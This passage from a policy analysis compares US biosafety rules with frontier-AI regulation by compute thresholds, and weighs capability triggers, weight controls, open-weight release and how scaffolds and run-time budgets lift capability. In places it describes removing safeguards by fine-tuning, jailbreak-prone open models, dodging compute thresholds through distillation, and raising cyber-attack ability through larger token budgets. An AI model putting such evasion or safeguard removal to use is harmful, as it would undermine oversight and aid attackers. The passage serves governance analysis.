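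NIH sends the documents to a single review body for the whole government. The policy calls it an independent third party, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise ranges from microbiology to law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". Officials can request a 30-day review in a declared emergency or when national security requires it. The agency makes the decision after receiving the recommendation.

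If the project goes ahead, the university reviews the plan at least once a year. If the virus begins to infect human cells much better than expected, so that the work may count as dangerous, the virologist must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours.

A different virologist might attest that the same proposal carried no such risk. NIH would still review the attestation, but the proposal would go to the national body only if NIH objected. The main later check is an optional audit, in which the national body can examine a random selection of up to 25 per cent of each year's negative attestations. It could examine very few and still comply.

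The penalties are severe for research funding. An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose current grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Award contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which can expose violators to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can also bring penalties, even if the mistake was innocent.

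### Implementation

Most of this depended on guidance that the agencies had not yet written. One part of the policy gave them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue it to research institutions. Another gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to publish implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, uses the 120-day figure and adds that the agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body.

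The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body exist. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the agency's own requirements as not yet established and the flagged projects as paused. The old policies no longer applied by then, because the new one had formally replaced them.

### Tuberculosis and the cost of a broad definition

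The suspension shows how officials applied such a definition without a list to narrow it. In July 2025 Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 awards that NIH had suspended. NIH flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. The 2024 policy had expressly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its list of covered agents.

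Officials flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the executive order's clause on resistance to treatment. The 2026 policy keeps that clause almost unchanged as its third outcome. Most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or evade the immune system. One standard way to prove that a mutation causes resistance is to put it into an ordinary strain and see whether the strain survives the drug. On a literal reading of the clause, that experiment confers resistance on a pathogen.

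Treatment Action Group replied that this resistance already exists in nature and that the studies are meant to defeat it. Some were even meant to weaken the bacterium. This is a good objection, because making a strain in the laboratory adds little danger if patients already carry similar strains. The seven outcomes include no test for how much danger an experiment adds. The condition about consequences for society could cover this, but only if reviewers compare the experiment with the existing risk, which the policy does not tell them to do.

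NIH staff had tried to make such distinctions. The Washington Post found that the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that agency experts had considered safe. NIH defended this in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had been told to identify every project that could meet the definition, but had decided for themselves which ones did, so Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

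Stopping everything that might be dangerous and then sorting it makes sense, but the sorting took too long for this to be a strong defence. The replacement policy took more than a year rather than a few weeks, and flagged projects were still waiting for a review body after it appeared.

Scientific societies also objected. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and other groups said that the suspended work was already highly scrutinised and that stopping it would make the country more vulnerable to disease. ASM criticised the 2026 policy on similar grounds. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

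Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist who also found gaps in the DNA screening rules, went further, saying the policy seemed "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, warned in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply the policy. That criticism is probably more damaging, both because it comes from a supporter of tighter regulation and because such a wide range of possible results gives scientists little idea of what to expect.

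The policy's defenders reply that some experiments are too dangerous to leave to scientists' discretion. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presented the explicit ban as the first of its kind and as a protection for American lives. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him arguing that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks, with scientists, institutions and funders all accountable for reporting them. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons.

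That last assurance covers making a vaccine more clearly than it covers the earlier research into what the vaccine should target, and much of the suspended tuberculosis work was that earlier research. The critics have good evidence about the pause, but their case against the permanent system is still a prediction, since the review body could approve most of what officials flagged.

### Relying on researchers to report themselves

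An inspector can check a freezer for pathogens but cannot check an experiment that has not happened yet. The 2026 policy therefore relies first on the researcher proposing the experiment, who knows the most about it but also wants the grant. Researchers who report that their experiment needs review must submit more documents, wait perhaps three months and possibly redesign the experiment. They can usually avoid all of this by reporting that it does not.

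The penalties, however, may lead a cautious scientist to declare a harmless project, or choose another subject, to avoid a five-year ban for misjudging a vague term. Dishonest scientists have less to fear, because an audit can compare an attestation with the written proposal but will not reveal an experiment that the proposal left out. The uncertainty may therefore mostly burden people who would have followed the rules anyway. Publishing decisions would help honest applicants by showing where reviewers draw the line. The review body must report on its recommendations every year, but it has to leave out anything that might compromise security or confidential business information.

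### Private money and work on computers

The policy applies through federal funding. An institution that takes any federal life science money must check all its life science research against the definitions, including privately funded projects. Each year it must also report to its main funding agency any privately funded work that is dangerous or potentially so. Boston University's argument about who paid for the 2022 experiments would no longer have kept them from officials' notice. But the federal ban would still not have covered them if the money was private, and officials would have had to decide which parent virus to compare the hybrid with.

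A company that takes no federal money has no binding duties under the policy. The government "strongly" encourages it to follow equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for future federal funding and contracts, but this warning means little to a company that never intends to apply. A university that gave up federal funding to escape review would lose much of its research budget, while a privately financed laboratory is already outside the binding requirements. According to the policy, a complete ban would need legislation, and privately funded research is left to a working group.

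Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Otherwise, a federally funded team may develop software that designs new biological agents, or use such software to design one, without review. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory and the work would meet one of the definitions. This exempts a large amount of harmless modelling, and a design cannot infect anyone until it is built. But a design is easy to copy, and whoever builds it may work in a private laboratory that the policy does not bind. The advisory board had discussed this risk by 2022, including programs that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

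## Model weights as the regulated unit

The July 2026 policy on risky biology does not cover computational work until someone plans to build the result. Frontier AI laws apply much earlier, when a developer trains a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. All three identify dangerous models by the amount of compute used to produce their weights.

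### The case for weights

The argument has four premises, and some are sounder than others.

A model's dangerous abilities and tendencies form during training, as its developer adjusts the weights. Every product built on those weights inherits these traits, which can include finding flaws in software or misleading the people testing the model. Anthropic found such a large increase in the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview that it gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it generally. The hazard existed before any public deployment. But a good scaffold can add a lot to what the same weights can do, so training is not the only source of dangerous abilities.

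Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator has only a few companies to watch. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million. The number of companies could grow. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so other organisations already have the chips for more large training runs.

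A model's weights are an identifiable file, so a developer can say where the file is, who can open it and when somebody last copied it. However, anyone who changes a few of the numbers has a different file that behaves almost identically. A rule about weights has to cover these near-copies, and the same problem arose with the select agent list and slightly different SARS viruses.

After a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Any duty to test the model for dangerous abilities must therefore apply before release, because a law that applies only after a harmful agent or deployment appears is too late to affect the release.

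These premises make a good case for protecting weights from theft and for testing a model before its developer gives anyone else access. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that, of the stricter requirements, security against theft was the closest to being ready for regulation, because standards for protecting other software carry over. The premises are much less useful for deciding what a hospital or a bank should do with a model it rents.

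### How the compute trigger works

Legislators chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts. It also used to predict a model's ability quite well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind this, under which a model's prediction error falls at a steady, predictable rate as developers add data and compute to pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Regulators could therefore forecast roughly what a training run would produce from the data and compute that went into it.

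A common approximation for the compute in that stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model trains on. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all.

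Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer training on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross California's threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N counts only that fraction, so a model with a very large weights file can have a modest compute figure.

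A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of it, would take about 104 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the EU's version of this method and shows how many small decisions go into the total. For example, the developers used 32 extra chips to score the model's answers during one kind of training, and counted them as a separate block of hardware.

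### Which models are over the lines

Most developers keep their compute figures secret, so the public numbers are largely Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Uncertain |
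| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first that it placed above 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok-3 had used more than four times the compute of California's 10^26 threshold before the bill became law, but Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs.

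The number of models above compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that legislators meant for a handful of exceptional models could soon cover hundreds unless it is raised.

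In December 2026 the opposite problem got more attention. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish added that relying on that threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, passes on a clarification that the figures include training after pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

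Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller companies and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold alone would cover many unremarkable models, including Llama 3.1. But a minimum company size would spare small developers, and Anthropic's proposal is already limited to large ones. McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the idea that all dangerous models are far above the threshold.

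Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move a model across a compute threshold. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but elsewhere Epoch AI expects that the model cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest a figure well above 10^26.

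### What the count leaves out

Training compute became a worse guide to ability when developers learned to get more from the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. New methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success, then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In the paper's example, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less total training compute.

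*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses OpenAI's measurements to compare GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, the two models were about equally good at predicting unseen text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Limiting only pretraining would give developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

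California's definition, which the state's Department of Technology must review, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in the total number of operations. But reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining does, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. A developer that moves a month of chip time from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore usually report fewer operations, and may get a more capable model.

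More compute does not guarantee a better model either. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A compute trigger therefore covers some models it should exclude and misses others it should cover.

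Training on another model's output raises a harder accounting question. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters trains on them. There are at least three defensible totals for the small model:

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
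|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| That, plus generating the text | 9.2 × 10^24 | No, just |
| That, plus training the large model | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

Epoch AI leaves open whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train any other model that wrote its training text, known as synthetic data. If that compute is excluded, a company can easily evade the rule by keeping a large model private and selling a small one trained on its output. Including it would cover thousands of small models trained on the output of large ones, most of them harmless. A developer that trains on text from somebody else's model also may not know how much compute that model took to train.

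The compute total usually excludes failed runs and experiments. Discarded weights can't hurt anyone, but companies use experiments to learn how to get more from each operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the compute counted for its main model fell.

The cost of reaching any fixed compute threshold also falls. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could do more than 20 runs of that size every month, each over the EU's threshold. The compute in frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. As hardware improves, a fixed threshold therefore comes within reach of ordinary companies,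 while better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of those companies, but it would also exclude more dangerous models.

It can also be unclear when a changed model counts as a new one. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, although R1 was much better at reasoning. California adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. If two unrelated companies each used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the same weights, the wording seems to make the result a frontier model without making either company a frontier developer. The EU has a separate rule for firms that modify models.

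According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments can use compute to prevent dangerous training, rather than just attach paperwork to it, only if two further conditions hold. Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that can be monitored, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many small clusters, threatens the first condition. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for traffic between them, but a competent adversary might hide that traffic. McCandlish's figures bear on the second condition, since models at the frontier of ability are now appearing below 10^26.

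Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which developers to question, though it is a poor way to decide which of their models is dangerous. A compute threshold separates perhaps a few dozen developers from everyone else at almost no cost, and a company that stays far below it usually ends up with a less capable model.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, took this approach. Its definition, as Bullock and colleagues recount, covered large general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if safeguards kept users from using those abilities. Until officials wrote a more detailed rule, the order used a training compute threshold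 of 10^26 FLOP as a stand-in. The threshold was only 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model can be dangerous in its own field.

The EU's AI Act combines a capability test with a compute threshold. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

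The main advantage of a capability trigger is that it doesn't become obsolete when algorithms improve, but capability is hard to measure. General-purpose models do too many things for any fixed set of test questions to capture, and a company facing fines needs to know whether the law applies to it. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a capability trigger also can't require a developer to secure the weights from the first day of training. California's technology department must prefer definitions that let a developer find out early whether it is covered, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A capability trigger does badly on all three criteria, while a compute trigger does well on the first two.

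The most serious objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a trigger based on test results rewards developers for not testing. Lawmakers can largely answer this by basing the duty to test on something a company can't avoid knowing, such as its compute or revenue, and basing any stricter duties on the test results.

California moved partway towards this while drafting Senate Bill 53. An Assembly committee kept a compute trigger and added a revenue one, then required developers to set capability thresholds in their own safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. Developers who must test can still choose easy tests or set high thresholds, so the requirement reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Outside testing would reduce it further, but the legislature dropped an independent audit requirement before passing the bill.

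Bullock and colleagues also consider a trigger based on how little is known about a model. The rules would cover a new AI model until regulators understood it. US chemicals law works somewhat like this, requiring a manufacturer to get permission to make a substance that is not on the government's list of familiar ones. The idea fits the reason for worrying about frontier models. It would also reverse the logic of the select agent list, which covers a pathogen only after scientists have studied it. But someone would have to decide when a model was familiar enough, and in practice they would probably fall back on compute or test scores.

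### Senate Bill 1047 and the veto

California considered a demanding law centred on models before it passed a more modest one. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to guard against critical harms. It would also have let the Attorney General sue them, protected whistleblowers and, according to LegiPlex's summary, created a Board of Frontier Models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the provisions critics disliked most: new liability for harm, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and a duty on cloud companies to check customers' identities.

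The version of the bill that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would have kept the law up to date as algorithms improved. After companies complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the second criterion and required a covered model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

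Bullock and colleagues point out that the first version of the bill guarded against covering too little and the final one against covering too much. Later events suggest that the legislators removed the wrong part. The final bill would not have covered the frontier Claude models of 2026 that used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the May version probably would have. A state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost floor. If chip prices followed Epoch AI's trend, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $45 million in 2026. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore have added almost no models.

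Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to its choice of regulated unit. In his veto message, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Later developments have supported the first objection. The second is less convincing for the harms the bill targeted, since a stolen or published model can help a terrorist whether or not it is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital.

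A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown and cloud provisions. Its duties are mostly publishing and reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across US states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that resembled existing company practice became law. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, copies the 10^26 definition (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). SB 1047's failure is better evidence of how much legislators will ask of developers than of whether models are the right thing to regulate.

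### Controls on possession and transfer

A government can also control who may hold model weights or send them abroad, as it does with dangerous pathogens. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that required licences to export the weights of some closed models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the rule identified these "controlled models" by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. When the rule appeared, Epoch AI's records contained no released model above that threshold. The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. In May the department announced that it was withdrawing the framework, before companies had to comply with most of it.

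An older warning about such rules comes from the 1990s, when US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and as Bullock and colleagues relate, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

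China proposed its own controls in October 2026. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to the same models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Restricting deployment but not access makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the weights, because a foreign customer of an online service can't copy or retrain the model, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. It makes less sense as protection against misuse, which the commerce ministry gave as one of its aims, because someone can get help with a cyberattack from either an overseas deployment or an online service.

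Rules on possessing model weights work best while few people hold them. A register of companies holding frontier weights would be shorter than the select agent programme's register for dangerous microbes and toxins. Regulators could require these companies to have access controls, background checks and hired hackers who try to break in. But such rules can't extend to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Weights are also easier to move than microbes, since a thief needs only a network connection and a disk.

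### Open-weight release

The decision to publish an open-weight model may be the last point at which anyone can impose a safety duty and expect it to remain effective. A law can still punish misuse after release, but it can't keep the model's safeguards in place.

Supporters of open release have good reasons to resist restrictions. Independent researchers can examine the weights, including for hidden flaws that an online service would never reveal. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records there, and small companies can build products without depending on a supplier that may raise prices or withdraw a model. Supporters also argue that only the risk added by a release should count. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking the release gives up these benefits while preventing little harm.

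That last argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. Supporters can say that a published model therefore rarely has new abilities. Opponents can reply that the closed model had monitoring and safeguards, and that the open one soon gives the same abilities to people the closed service would have refused. The lag also gave defenders time when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to them first, because they could begin repairing software before comparable abilities spread. But a few months is a short time to fix the computers of a hospital or a power company.

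The evidence on safeguards mostly favours the opponents. Light fine-tuning can undo refusals that a developer adds late in training, so researchers have tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as an agent with a search tool might do. The experiments also used models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models.

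Developers can test before release what a hostile user could make of a model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that it was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the company went ahead with the release. This is a better test for an open release than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. But it covers only the attacks and tools available at the time, and users can keep improving a published model for years.

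A compute threshold may miss the releases where it matters most. Singer and Phillips-Robins observed in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest open-weight models fell below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For open models, a lower threshold or a capability test would track the hazard better. Either would still bind only developers within the law's reach, and users in California can download models published anywhere.

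## How much scaffolding adds to what a model can do

If the choice of scaffold and running time makes little difference to what a model does, a law can regulate the weights and mostly ignore the rest. If it makes a large difference, two companies running identical weights may pose quite different hazards.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to measure the difference came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as giving a model a web browser or having it write out its reasoning. They then converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches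 a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach it. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Take a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a technique with a gain of 5:

5 × (4 × 10^25) = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

On that benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, the model now performs like one trained with twice California's compute threshold, though its own training compute is still well below the threshold.

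Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. The cost of running the model varied much more:

| Technique | Gain | Extra training | Running cost | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times | No |
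| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times | No |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times | No |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times | No, but it needs a second trained model |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | No increase | Yes |

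The LATS scaffold uses extra compute at run time because it calls the model up to 80 times. It tries five options at each of up to eight steps, with one call to write each option and another to criticise it (5 × 8 × 2 = 80). With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at writing short programs, although GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applies only to the benchmark that produced it. A high figure may also reflect how little extra training helps on that benchmark, rather than how much the technique helps. The unit works badly for agents, because a model without tools can't browse the web however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, and researchers have since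 done so.

### The same model under different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from three companies on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The design called for each model to attempt every question three times under each of three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another has it write a complete plan and then carry it out. The most elaborate uses the same model in three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress.

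Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent of the harder questions correctly under ReAct and 84 per cent under the three-role scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that a software fault disrupted, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct version also had somewhat different tools, so the structure of the loop may not explain the whole gap. This matters less for legislation than for science, because the tools are also part of the scaffold.

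Results on coding are less consistent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. But METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with the same model. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's general-purpose scaffold in only 14.5 per cent of samples.

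The two results can both be right, because the gain depends on the tasks and on the starting scaffold, and METR's default scaffolds were already competent. Chance also affects scores on small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 26.7 points, but that was only four of 15 tasks. Running another model twice under identical settings changed its result by two tasks.

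A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds but succeed at different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code. On 12 of the 39 tasks, however, the model succeeded with one scaffold and failed with the other. An evaluator concerned about one dangerous task could therefore learn little from the average score.

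A scaffold often changes the cost of solving a task more than the chance of solving it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to 40-fold differences in the tokens used per solved task, while the share of tasks that a given model solved varied by at most 8 percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases saves as much as roughly two years of falling prices. Lower costs matter for safety because they let more people afford a hazardous capability, or let the same person make many more attempts.

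Some models also work better in certain scaffolds. In *AgencyBench* (2026), commercial models did best in their own developers' agent software, while two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6 and 8.6 per cent in Anthropic's. The comparison used only ten scenarios, but it suggests that a downloaded model may do noticeably better in software its developer didn't write.

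### More compute at run time

An agent that works for longer generates more tokens, and evaluators usually cap the total. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual cap. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack.

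That makes hacking a case where the cap matters a great deal. AISI measures cyber ability by time horizon, here the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The estimates depend heavily on the budget:

| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

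At the frontier, using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that such horizons were doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months, or 2.8 doublings, to achieve the same sevenfold increase. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend, so the same increase may now take less time.

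Tests with a low token limit miss some abilities. AISI had earlier reported that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A larger exercise simulated a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### One agent or many

Several copies of a model can also work as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models from three companies. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total compute, so a team could not do better just by using more compute.

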